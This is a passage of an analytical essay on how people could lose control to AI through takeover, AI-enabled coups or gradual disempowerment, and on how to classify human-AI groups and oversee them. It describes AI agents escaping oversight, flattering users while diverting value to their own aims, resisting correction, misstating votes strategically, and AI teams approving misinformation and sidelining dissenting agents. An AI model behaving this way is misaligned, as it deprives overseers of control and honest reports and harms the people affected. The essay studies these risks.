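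The average speed of adoption is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because a takeover or a coup might need AI in only one AI company and one army, not in every hospital and accountancy firm. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that an AI company's internal research gives it no power over a country, and that armies can adopt AI slowly and keep people in command of weapons by law. These limits would protect well against an agent, and against a plotter who has to obey the law until the day of the coup. They would protect much less against a head of state who can change the law and order the army to move faster, as the UAE's leaders have ordered their ministries to do.

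## A state and an economy that stop depending on people

People could also lose control of the future without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this might happen while companies, parliaments and courts stay in place. AI would take over more and more of the work inside these institutions, until people had little influence over what the institutions did. They think the loss of control could become global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to human extinction. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this loss.

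### Why institutions serve people

Their argument starts from a reason for treating people well that doesn't depend on goodwill:

1. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. People can strike, emigrate, stop buying or disobey, so even selfish leaders have a reason to keep them fairly healthy, educated and content.
3. AI becomes able to do the work better or more cheaply, and institutions that refuse to use it fall behind those that do.
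4. An institution then loses less when people refuse to cooperate, so it has less reason to serve them.
5. It increasingly does whatever keeps it rich, secure or large, whether or not that is good for anyone.

None of these steps requires an AI that seeks power or a person with bad intentions. Laws and elections would remain, but they might work less well once the state no longer needed its people. The paper's closest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from resources such as oil and depends less on taxing its people. Many rentier states are undemocratic. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still needs its people's work. Its example gives some reason to hope that institutions that already work well can last, but it doesn't show what would happen in a state that needed almost nobody.

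### The economy, culture and the state

People would lose their wages and then their role in most economic decisions. Firms make what someone will pay for, so an economy in which workers earn most of the income produces a lot of food, housing and entertainment. If automated firms did most of the buying, more of the output could be chips and power stations for those firms.

Until now, a community whose beliefs led it to stop growing food would starve or lose out to its neighbours, so beliefs that harmful rarely spread far. If AI grew the food, such beliefs could last much longer. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the report on AI-enabled coups, rejects much of the paper but agrees with this point. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and could exploit their psychological weaknesses.

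Politicians would rely on AI to advise on legislation, draft it and carry it out, as the UAE already plans to do. Officials might come to see human decisions as slow or even as a security risk. The government could become very effective, and better at monitoring and influencing its citizens, while elections and public debate affected its actions less and less.

### A government that stops living on wages

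An example with invented numbers shows how a government's interests could change even if its members' values did not. At first, the government raises $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on automated firms. Twenty years later, it raises $20 billion from wages and $180 billion from automated firms. In both periods, it has $10 billion to spend on either a health and training programme, which would raise wages by 15%, or new power stations, which would raise automated firms' profits by 10%. Revenue from the tax on wages or on automated firms would rise by the same percentage as the wages or profits.

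| Billions of dollars | At first | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 80 | 20 |
| Tax on automated firms | 20 | 180 |
| Extra tax from the health and training programme | 12 | 3 |
| Extra tax from the power stations | 2 | 18 |
| Wage tax lost in a month-long general strike | 6.7 | 1.7 |

At first, the programme brings in more than it costs, while the power stations lose $8 billion. Twenty years later, the programme loses $7 billion and the power stations gain $8 billion. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would have chosen the programme at first and the power stations later. Over the same period, the cost of a general strike falls from nearly 7% of annual revenue to less than 1%.

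The government could afford the programme more easily than before, because its revenue has doubled. It has lost a financial reason to pay for health and training, but voters can still give it a political one. In a country of 20 million people, half of the tax on automated firms would come to $4,500 per person per year, so a party that promised to share it out would probably be popular. People's welfare would therefore depend much more on whether their votes still affected what the government did.

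### How one loss leads to another

Votes would protect people less if the economy and culture had changed too. Automated firms now supply 90% of this government's revenue, so it has to take their threats to leave seriously. If a quarter of them left over a new tax, the government would lose $45 billion, more than twice what it raises from wages. The firms could also fund AI-generated campaigns against the tax, aimed at voters who get most of their news from AI. A government that no longer feared those voters would have less reason to protect independent news or small savers. People with less money would then have less to spend on politics and culture that served them.

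One of the paper's authors complained that Davidson had considered the economy in isolation. This author was most concerned about the spread of the idea that people should hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson accepted that ordinary economic competition could encourage this idea, but he wondered why the three domains wouldn't reinforce one another in the opposite direction, since they start in fairly good condition.

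The outcome in the invented country could be good or bad for voters, depending partly on when they act. If they wrote their share of the firms' taxes into the constitution in the fifth year, when taxes on wages still funded most of the government, they would have money of their own to defend that share later. If they waited until the twentieth year, they would have to rely on goodwill to get it.

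### Whether ownership would protect people

People who lose their wages could still have an income. Davidson expects them to keep owning capital, such as shares and land, and to have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems could earn money, he thinks they would probably save little, because companies could keep making more of them until each one's pay barely covered the cost of running it. A state could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people.

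Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. But another participant noted that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn a wage, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

Kulveit also compared future owners to the British king, in whose name the tax authority still collects money but who has little say over how it is used. Another reader objected that the history of kings looked more like a takeover than a gradual decline, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne after he too defied Parliament. This is a good objection to the comparison as an account of how power is lost, but the comparison still shows that someone can keep a title and a comfortable income long after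 losing power.

In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author said that he has very little sense of what his own shares are doing, and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in their companies. A commenter agreed but replied that companies still work for their owners' benefit, and asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. The commenter also asked why a politician couldn't win an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods.

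Both may be right, because ownership protects income better than it protects control. A shareholder can live comfortably on her dividends while knowing nothing about the company, but then she isn't steering it. Another commenter quoted the researcher Paul Christiano on how owners could lose influence while keeping their wealth. Suppose people own 99% of the world's resources and AI with different aims owns 1%. If the AI spends all of its resources on influencing the long-term future and people spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI accounts for about 9% of that spending. Christiano sees this as a limited, one-time loss of influence.

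Ownership would help least the many people who own almost nothing. When the participants discussed this, for example, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. Davidson agrees that wealth would probably become much more concentrated. One remedy he considers is for the state to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then depend less on a new payment every year, but the state would have to set this up while ordinary voters could still force it to.

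### Whether loyal AI would warn people in time

Davidson's other main argument is that if the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies had truthful AI that did what they wanted, it would warn them that they were about to lose control. He thinks the group would be small enough to agree on a way to stop it. He guesses that if researchers solved AI alignment, the disempowerment of everyone would be ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He wrote these rough notes after a couple of days with the paper, so the figure is only a rough indication of his view.

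Kulveit thinks this picture gives individual leaders too much credit, because people nominally in charge of a large institution are often more like its servants. If a government's AI served the government as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions that none of them had shaped. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, which both citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson asked why officials in the first case wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

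One possible answer is that they wouldn't want to know. Leaders already appoint bad advisers and ignore good ones. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", meaning that an AI that only satisfies unwise people's preferences won't make them wiser. If a policy has one good effect and one bad one, the AI can also change what people prefer by choosing which to emphasise.

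Leaders might also understand the choice and still make it. One of the paper's authors imagines someone who agrees to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years, after which an AI can do as it pleases with everything he controls. The more leaders accepted such a deal, the harder it would be for the others to keep up without doing the same.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for the paper. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, as do several rival groups of countries. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them, and companies stop offering AI that is truthful on awkward subjects because it makes them look bad. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives its owner a little value and diverts more than 99% to its own purposes. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on such a scale. Sharma and colleagues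 have already found some evidence for the first step, as users gave better ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them.

Davidson also objects to treating every decision handed to AI as a loss of control. People might have more control if AI understood their wishes and carried them out more competently than they could. They would then still be steering, even if they did very little themselves, unless the AI had been shaping their wishes.

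### Whether people would push back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks the paper leaves out most of what a society does when it feels threatened. He points out that all of the paper's feedback loops make things worse and none slows the process. People who expected to lose their jobs or influence might organise, and others might organise against them. Countries would adopt AI at different speeds. Some people would grow attached to it, while others would resist because they felt pushed.

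Much of this would depend on what people believed about AI, whether or not they were right. Jedlička compares the situation to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before such AI existed. He calls this a "social singularity".

Jedlička has identified a real gap, but conflict would not necessarily help people keep control. A government that feared unrest might give its police more AI. Resistance also tends to work best when people can withhold something the other side needs, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Workers in the invented country could put far more pressure on their government in the first year than in the twentieth.

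Davidson suggests that most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He argues that people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have powerful AI to help with it. Waiting seems reasonable for problems that people could still fix late, but it is riskier for protections they can win only while institutions need people.

### What the evidence covers so far

Most of this debate relies on argument and historical comparison. Sharma and colleagues tested one small part of it, whether people hand their judgements to AI. They found that both the potential for disempowerment and the signs that it had happened tended to rise with the severity of warning signs they call amplifying factors. This is a correlation within conversations between individuals and a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether a ministry or a company serves people less when it needs them less.

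Researchers could test that step without waiting for more advanced AI. They could check whether governments that come to depend less on wage taxes then spend a smaller share of their budgets on schools and health than similar governments that still depend on those taxes. There are also plans for an index of how much influence people are losing. Another project would train language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and compare their forecasts with what happened. If the forecasts were accurate, people might trust the models more to predict the effects of current policies.

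### Competition that leaves no room for steering

Competition drives much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and *The Choice Transition* explains why AI could make it harsher. A company today can spend money on its owners' or employees' values and still survive, because its competitors can't easily expand to replace it and their owners and employees have consciences too. AI-run companies might expand easily and have no conscience to restrain them. Any company, party or state that pursued something other than efficiency and growth would then lose ground to those that pursued only these.

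Suppose that a company that reinvests everything grows by 10% a year, while one that spends some of its income on its owners' ideals grows by 8%. If they start at the same size, the first will be two and a half times as large as the second after 50 years. If AI made everything happen ten times as fast, that gap would open in five years.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that this would permanently rule out deliberate steering. They expect highly optimised systems to work on behalf of others who are less ruthless. Those others could eventually understand the situation well enough to make agreements that end it. They concede that this might fail if too many systems escaped oversight or worked against it.

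Agreements could also fail for more ordinary reasons. The parties might disagree about how to divide the benefits, or two countries might each want proof that the other's AI would keep its promises. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas hope that AI inspectors could examine secret systems without leaking what they learn. In his case for the paper, Davidson describes how inspections could stall because neither country would let the other's AI inspect its training data and code until it had inspected that AI.

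Even a successful agreement might not last forever because, as Elias Schmied pointed out in a comment on *The Choice Transition*, competition could continue inside whatever steers the future. Suppose that a world government funds research projects and gives more money to those that get results. Projects that are also good at gaining influence start with 1% of the money, and their funding grows by 5% a year, while funding for the rest grows by 2%. After about 160 years, the influential projects have half of the money, although nobody decided that they should.

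The government could try to reward success without giving the winners more power, as a chess federation gives its champion a title but no extra votes. It would then have to recognise power in every form, including the influence of an adviser everyone consults. This would be difficult but not obviously impossible, and Schmied doesn't claim that permanent steering is impossible.

Schmied also argues, in *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, that people might not notice they are losing, because a process that rewards growth and power will at first benefit those it relies on. The wild ancestor of the chicken numbered perhaps tens of millions. By 1700, there were about a billion chickens, and farmers gave them extra food and shelter from predators. Then antibiotics, vaccines and added vitamin D made it possible to keep huge numbers of them crowded indoors, usually in terrible conditions. He got these figures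 from one AI model and had another copy check them, so they are rough, but the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers.

*Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon* adds that people should expect to do well just before something replaces them. An economy has to grow a great deal before it can build AI, and that growth benefits people first. Two centuries of rising living standards are therefore weaker evidence of a good future than they seem. Schmied acknowledges that people are far more powerful and competent than chickens, which had no chance to discuss factory farming before it began.

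### Whether anyone would be steering

If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment would leave a few people in control, much as an AI-enabled coup would. If nobody kept much influence, AI agents or institutions with few people in them might steer the future, or nothing might. The substitution test can help distinguish these outcomes.

AI agents would be steering the future if events followed the agents' own aims. Suppose an AI manages a pension fund whose charter requires the fund to invest in housing, but the AI prefers to build computing centres. The AI would be steering the fund if changing its preferences greatly altered what the fund built, while rewriting the charter had little effect.

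In other cases, an institution's charter might determine what it pursues. An AI-run tax authority could go on raising as much revenue as possible even after every citizen and minister wanted something else, if none of them could change its instructions. Replacing its AI with another that followed the same instructions would change its behavior little, but giving it a new target, such as public health, would change its behavior a great deal. The goal would come from the authority, as it does from the firm in *Decomposing Agency*, even though neither has a mind of its own.

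Nothing would be steering the future if competition produced the same result whatever anyone wanted. Suppose that 50 companies own all the land along a country's rivers, and each uses AI that is completely loyal to its owner. All 50 owners want to leave the rivers wild, but any company that does so grows more slowly, and a competitor eventually buys it. Factories soon line the rivers, as they would have if the owners had wanted golf courses, even though every AI obeyed its owner.

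The river owners would have the best chance of recovering control, since their AI still obeys them and an agreement they could enforce would save whatever was left. Citizens could regain control of the tax authority only by recovering the legal power to change its target. Agents with aims of their own would have a reason to resist any correction. If the river owners never reached an agreement, an AI agent or an institution might be the first to bring the competition under control, and it would then steer the future.

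## When a combination of humans and AI counts as a new agent

The cases so far differ most in who supplies the goals and who can overrule the result.

| Case | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Implementation | Who can overrule | How far ahead and how widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs' boutique | Owners set profit; Luna chose the kind of shop | Luna, with corrections from clerks | Mostly Luna | Luna for orders, people for physical work | Andon Labs | Months; one shop |
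| A person with an AI | The person, sometimes under the AI's influence | Both | Both | Mostly the person | The person | Usually days; one job or life |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Leaders | Agents; people read summaries | People choose projects, agents plan tasks | Mostly agents | Leaders, once they know of a problem | Years; much of AI research |
| Albania | Rama's government | Officials | Officials | Officials | Officials, courts, voters | Years; public tenders |
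| UAE | Rulers and cabinet | Officials and agents | Ministers, with AI advice | Officials, increasingly agents | The rulers | Years; a whole country |
| AI takeover (projected) | AI | AI | AI | AI | Nobody | Perhaps centuries; the world |
| AI-enabled coup (projected) | A few people | AI | AI | AI | Those few, if the AI is loyal | Perhaps centuries; a country or more |
| Gradual disempowerment (projected) | Institutions, AI or nobody | AI | AI | AI | People, on paper | Unclear; the world |

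The table lists what each combination is made of, but not whether it is one agent or several working together. The same question arose about companies, courts and states long before AI, and philosophers have worked out some answers.

### How a group can hold a view that most of its members reject

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents. They define an agent as something with beliefs about how things are, desires about how they should be, and the ability to act on both. A company can meet all three conditions through its forecasts, its targets and the work of its staff. A group agent is an organised group whose beliefs and aims are not simply those of its members.

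A group's view can't always be what most of its members think. Suppose a city committee consists of an engineer, a treasurer and an AI system with a vote. The committee will build a flood barrier if and only if it is both needed and affordable.

| Member | Is it needed? | Is it affordable? | Should the city build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treasurer | Yes | No | No |
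| AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but different majorities think that the barrier is needed, that it is affordable, and that the city shouldn't build it. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Changing the voting rule doesn't easily remove the dilemma, because theorems show that any plausible method that settles each question separately has a similar problem.

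The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises, need and affordability, and deriving its decision from the results. It then builds the barrier, although two of its three members are against it. Outsiders could predict this decision from the committee's stated beliefs, but they would get it wrong if they asked each member whether to build the barrier. List and Pettit credit a group with a mind of its own in this sense.

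*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) describes a court of three judges. A defendant is liable if he did a certain act, his contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge doubts a different one of these points, so two of the three judges accept each point. If the court votes point by point, it finds the defendant liable even though all three judges think he isn't.

In the flood example, replacing the AI with a third official who held the same opinions would produce the same result. A group that includes AI can therefore be an agent without being a new kind of agent.

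An AI member could still change the committee's decision by voting strategically. The AI opposes the barrier, but if it honestly votes that the barrier is affordable, the committee will build it. If the AI voted that the barrier was unaffordable, the committee would reject the barrier. The treasurer could also get the barrier rejected by voting that it was unnecessary. If both voted strategically, the committee would officially conclude that the barrier was neither needed nor affordable, although most members believe the opposite on each question. The following year, the committee might refuse to buy pumps because it had decided that there was little risk of flooding.

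A group that often misinforms itself like this is hard to predict from its stated beliefs, which makes it a poor agent. People also vote strategically, but the same AI model could sit on every committee in the city, and its small misstatements could together have the effect of a citywide policy.

### Members in name only

A group can keep all its members but stop using their judgement. Suppose nine judges decide cases independently and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 90% of the time, because the court is wrong only when at least five judges are wrong about the same case. If all nine still sign every verdict but follow one AI model that is also right 70% of the time, the court is right only 70% of the time.

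Five votes decide every case, so the model controls the court once five judges follow it. The other four can't change a verdict, however carefully they study the evidence. Accuracy suffers even with fewer followers. With three followers and six independent judges, the court would be right about 82% of the time.

If the model were right 95% of the time, nine judges who followed it would do better than nine who thought for themselves, so a defendant who wanted the correct verdict should prefer the court that follows the model. But this argument works only where someone can check which verdict was correct. When a court has to weigh a child's safety against a parent's rights, people disagree about the correct answer, and a figure like 95% would mostly measure how often the model agreed with whoever scored it.

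Large groups are also a problem for the substitution test. As List points out, no single voter makes the difference when a vote is not close, even if everyone in the majority wholeheartedly supported the decision. Reversing one judge's aims in a 7–2 vote, for example, would not change the outcome. List mentions a subtler criterion, which counts a member as a contributor if her vote was a necessary part of some set of votes that was enough for the result. Each of the seven judges meets this criterion, because her vote and four others from the majority were enough to decide the case, but those four alone were not.

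However, if all seven had copied the same model, this criterion would count seven contributors even though their judgement came from one source. The substitution test works better if we simultaneously change the aims of everyone who depends on the same source.

### The case against group agents

Social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, as List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. We have reason to regard something as real if our best explanations require it, at least until better ones come along, and people believe in gravity on the same grounds. Some philosophers, however, think that group minds are only a figure of speech. Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist a law only means that most industrial workers are. List accepts that this may be true of a social class,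 which has no procedure for forming a view, but denies that it is true of a firm.

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, disagrees. Her alternative comes from the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who traces human cooperation to early people who had to hunt together or starve. When several hunters agree to chase an antelope, each adjusts his intentions to fit the others'. On this account, the hunters and their agreement exist, but there is no additional agent that wants the antelope.

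Spiegel accepts that it is often simpler to talk about a group as one agent. It is also simpler to describe a gas by its temperature than by the motion of every particle, although physicists can derive the temperature from the motion. In her view, the discursive dilemma shows that a voting rule has failed, and members can change the rule or accept the result without acquiring a shared mind. She gives a similar answer to the argument that we need group agents to have someone to blame. The United States fined Facebook about $5 billion over a privacy scandal because it was impractical to find every individual at fault, and the cost may have fallen on employees who knew nothing about it.

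Spiegel is right that a useful description can be false, which is also the weakness of the intentional stance. Her reply about voting is less convincing. If the flood committee keeps its rule, the city gets a barrier because of the rule, not because of what the members want for the city. Spiegel could answer that the members at least intended to follow the rule.

That answer is harder to give for a group with an AI in it. Tomasello's hunters share a goal and want to belong to the group, but the AI on the committee may have no such wish. If it doesn't, people's intentions can't fully explain what the committee does. A sceptic could still explain it by the people and the software together, without treating the group as an agent, so adding an AI doesn't prove that group agents exist. But whether the committee is really an agent matters less for deciding who steers than whose change of mind would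 alter its decisions.

### Centaurs everywhere

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, all from a research team at Google, take nearly the opposite view from Spiegel. They use "centaur", a term from chess, for any actor that is neither purely human nor purely machine. One person might direct many AI agents, one AI might serve many people, or many of each might work together in shifting groups. They cite corporations and states as precedents, which act in ways that no member fully controls.

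They argue that intelligence has always grown by combining minds. A scribe who kept grain accounts in ancient Sumer did not understand how the accounts affected the economy. In their view, the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was. They also find something like a group inside single models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it begins to simulate conversations between several points of view, with questions and corrections.

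This view may well describe how a lot of future work will get done, but it counts too many combinations as new agents. On this view, a person may join and leave many such combinations in one day. List distinguishes acting together from forming a group agent. Two people who carry a sofa downstairs share a plan but don't create a third agent, and neither does someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email. A combination has a better claim to be an agent if its aims outlast the task and it has a settled way to decide what to do when its parts disagree.

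### Four classes

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas distinguish AI agents, augmented humans, and more complex blends that might be new steering entities. The last category is too broad to be very useful, because a blend can get its aims from its rules or from its AI, and correcting it would mean changing the rules in the first case and the AI in the second. Splitting the blends by the source of their aims gives four classes. This division is a new proposal that nobody has tested, although the idea of a group that gets its aims from its procedures draws heavily on List and Pettit.

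| Class | Where the aims come from | What would change most of the results |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The AI, even if a person gave it a broad goal | Giving the AI different aims |
| Augmented human or group | The people | The people changing their minds |
| Mixed group led by its procedures | Rules, charters or targets that are hard for anyone inside to change | Rewriting the rules |
| Mixed group led by its AI | The AI, although the group still relies on people's judgement or authority | Replacing the model |

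A mixed group led by its AI differs from an AI agent because it still depends on people for some of the thinking or for the authority to act, even though those people's aims no longer have much influence on what it does.

Suppose a planning office uses an AI to help decide 100 building applications. Researchers change one thing at a time and count how many decisions change. If the officials come to prefer tall buildings and 70 decisions change, the office is an augmented group. If the officials' new preference changes only five decisions, but rewriting the planning rules changes 70, the office is led by its procedures. If neither has much effect, but a new model with the same instructions decides 60 applications differently, the office is led by its AI. The new model would have to be about as capable as the old one, since a worse model would change decisions by making mistakes.

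The same combination can fall into different classes for different decisions. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action. Instead, she gives it a destination and it works out how to get there. She is an augmented human when choosing where the taxi goes, but the taxi is the agent when it has to brake within half a second, because there is no time to ask her.

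### Where the cases belong

Luna is an AI agent when it picks stock and sets prices for Andon Labs' boutique. Viewed over several years, the shop is better described as the project of an augmented group, because Andon Labs can replace Luna.

Most people who work with an AI are augmented humans. The doubtful cases are people who keep sending a partner the AI's words unchanged and then ask the AI what to say next. If the AI's leanings decide how the relationship goes, the person and the AI are close to a mixed group led by the AI. Most of Truth Terminal's followers had their own aims and the bot may have had none, so it is a less clear example of such a group than it seems.

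On present evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI are augmented groups, because their leaders can still redirect or pause the companies' AI agents. But during the attack on Hugging Face, some of the AI agents within OpenAI were not under its steering. Competition also limits how much the leaders of both companies can steer.

Albania's procurement system is hardly a combination of humans and AI yet, because officials still do the work. If Diella, the AI system, came to check bids against criteria fixed in law, and officials could not in practice depart from the result, a group of humans and AI led by its own procedures would be awarding the contracts.

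The UAE's cabinet is an augmented group that could move towards either kind of mixed group. If AI decided cases within a detailed framework that was hard to change, the procedures would be leading. But where national priorities are too vague to settle a question, the answer might depend on how the Cabinet AI Advisor weighs them. If ministers always accepted the Advisor's answer, they would be like the nine judges who follow one model.

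The projected routes are easier to classify, because the scenarios specify more about who would be in control. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* distinguishes futures in which a narrow actor imposes its goals on everyone from those in which competition gradually eliminates whatever doesn't help anyone compete. An AI takeover and an AI-enabled coup would both be of the first kind. The takeover would put AI agents in charge, and the coup would put an augmented group in charge if its AI really was loyal.

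Gradual disempowerment is closer to the second kind of future. It could produce mixed groups led by their AI or by their procedures, like the tax authority that keeps maximising revenue against everyone's wishes. It could also leave nothing in charge, and then there would be no steering entity to classify.

No existing mixed group of humans and AI is clearly led by its procedures or by its AI. Long before AI, companies and states followed rules that nobody inside them could easily change, so a mixed group led by its procedures would be new mainly because it needed so few people who might object. A mixed group led by its AI would be a more fundamental change, but so far the only evidence for one is a few borderline cases.

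### Who answers for what a mixed group does

In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the company sloppy at every level, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and List expects AI to create more of them. An AI system might do serious harm even if everyone who builds, owns and runs it is reasonably careful.

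List would hold people responsible for the parts they play in designing an AI system, operating it or authorising its use. But their shares may not add up to full responsibility for what the system does. Similarly, parents help make their children who they are, but we don't normally blame them for everything an adult child does.

List would fill the gap by also holding the company responsible, if it can judge right from wrong and act on that judgement, has the relevant information, and controls its choices. A company can meet these conditions through ethics committees and compliance departments. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet them one day, although he doesn't claim that any does yet.

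In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox argues that groups of people and AI complicate questions of responsibility. We don't consider a dog guilty when it dirties a carpet, because it has no grasp of morality, and he thinks present AI systems lack that grasp too. A company made only of people can get it from its members. A mixed company also has members who understand right and wrong, but he argues that it is culpable for a particular action only if people played an appropriate part in bringing it about.

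Storrs-Fox doubts that the human members would always form a group of their own, though blaming such a group would be simpler. The left-handed employees of a company, for example, are not a group agent, because only the company coordinates them. They would not become one just because AI took over the jobs of all the right-handed employees.

On a stricter view, a group can have a moral property, such as blame or an obligation, only if at least one of its members has it. People capable of moral judgement would then have to be suitably spread across the group's important roles and stay connected to what it does, so one person who signs the annual accounts would not be enough.

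These differences would matter if a bank's AI agents illegally turned down 1,000 loan applicants because of their race, while its 50 human employees ran the branches and never saw the decisions. List could hold the bank responsible if its systems could recognise and stop discrimination. On Storrs-Fox's view, the bank might not be culpable, since no person had a suitable part in the refusals. It would be perverse if a bank could escape blame by removing people from its worst decisions. Storrs-Fox sensibly concludes that regulators should require people in the right places, though he leaves open exactly which places those are. He also thinks that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of mixed groups, so that there is something to hold responsible.

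The law can make someone pay for harm without first deciding who is culpable. When an AI system can't be responsible for itself, List suggests strict liability, under which its owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was at fault. This would give owners a reason to make their systems safe and buy insurance. He would also let an AI system make high-stakes decisions by itself only if it is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives accept full responsibility for it.

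A fine on the bank could still hurt branch staff who had done nothing wrong, an objection Spiegel raises in Facebook's case. Courts would therefore have reason to also pursue the people who designed and authorised the lending system. Calling the bank a new steering entity should not reduce those people's responsibility.

### Whether aligning the AI aligns the whole

A mixed group may not be safe even if the AI in it reliably follows its developers' rules. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler case, organisations made up entirely of AI agents. They gave the same jobs to a single agent and to teams of agents running on the same model.

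In ten of the 12 jobs, an AI consultancy advised a client on a business problem, such as how to make a regional bank more profitable. The researchers based these ten jobs on real cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Both gave the agents an incentive to behave badly, because false articles attracted more views and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

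With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. For the consultancy, "ethics" meant how well a proposal fitted the principles Anthropic has published for Claude. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused the work more often, but leaving out refusals only reduced it from 2.9 to 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical in a blinded sample of 74.

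The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, a manager agent split each job into parts, and an agent that only had to project the bank's income gave little thought to whom the plan might hurt. Second, agents that raised concerns often got no reply, and the others then left them out of later emails. Reviewers did not help much either. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

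A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The figures below show how much lower the teams scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the news task, both the single agents and the teams behaved more ethically with the newer model, but the teams were still worse by the same margin. In the other two settings, the teams' business advantage almost disappeared along with the ethical gap, so a company would have had little reason to use a team.

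OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this is not very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams running on GPT-5 mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. All of these models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is now.

The experiments included no people, so they are only indirect evidence about mixed groups. People might notice what the agents missed. But an official who sees only a policy's cost is in much the same position as the agent that projected the bank's income, and people also leave difficult colleagues off emails. At the least, a developer's tests of a single model are weak evidence about how a ministry or company built on that model will behave.

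### What oversight has to look at

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux, who has modelled collective decisions with the mathematics of voting, suggests watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time people have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI is allowed to make. He worries that millions of reasonable choices to delegate could together leave no human really deciding anything.

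As with the Polish job centres, a low rate of overriding could just mean that the AI is usually right. The rate would also be the same whether a court's nine judges happened to agree with a model or copied it. The court could find out which by having the judges write down their opinions in some cases before seeing the model's answer. If those opinions often differed from the model's but the judges nearly always adopted its answer afterwards, the model would be deciding the cases.

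Overseers also need to know which objections never reached the person in charge. List supports a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka to give AI systems an "ethical black box", which would record their data and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. In a group of humans and AI, it would also have to record the messages between them, since a warning can fail to get through. Staff might reasonably dislike this, and some would raise their doubts where they wouldn't be recorded.

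Evans and colleagues want AI systems to check one another, much as branches of government do. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI might examine the executive branch's risk assessments. They compare such institutions to a courtroom, which works because everyone knows what a judge or a jury is supposed to do, whoever fills the role. But it matters who fills the roles when the same model fills all of them, as it did with Claudius and its manager. Shen and colleagues also found that simply adding reviewers did not close the ethical gap in their teams.

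The class also determines what overseers should examine. In an augmented group, they should watch the people in charge and whether the AI is changing what those people want. In a mixed group led by its AI, the model and its training matter most. The tax authority that goes on maximising revenue would be the easiest to misjudge, because the fault would lie in its target, and an inspector could find that every official was honest and every model worked as instructed.
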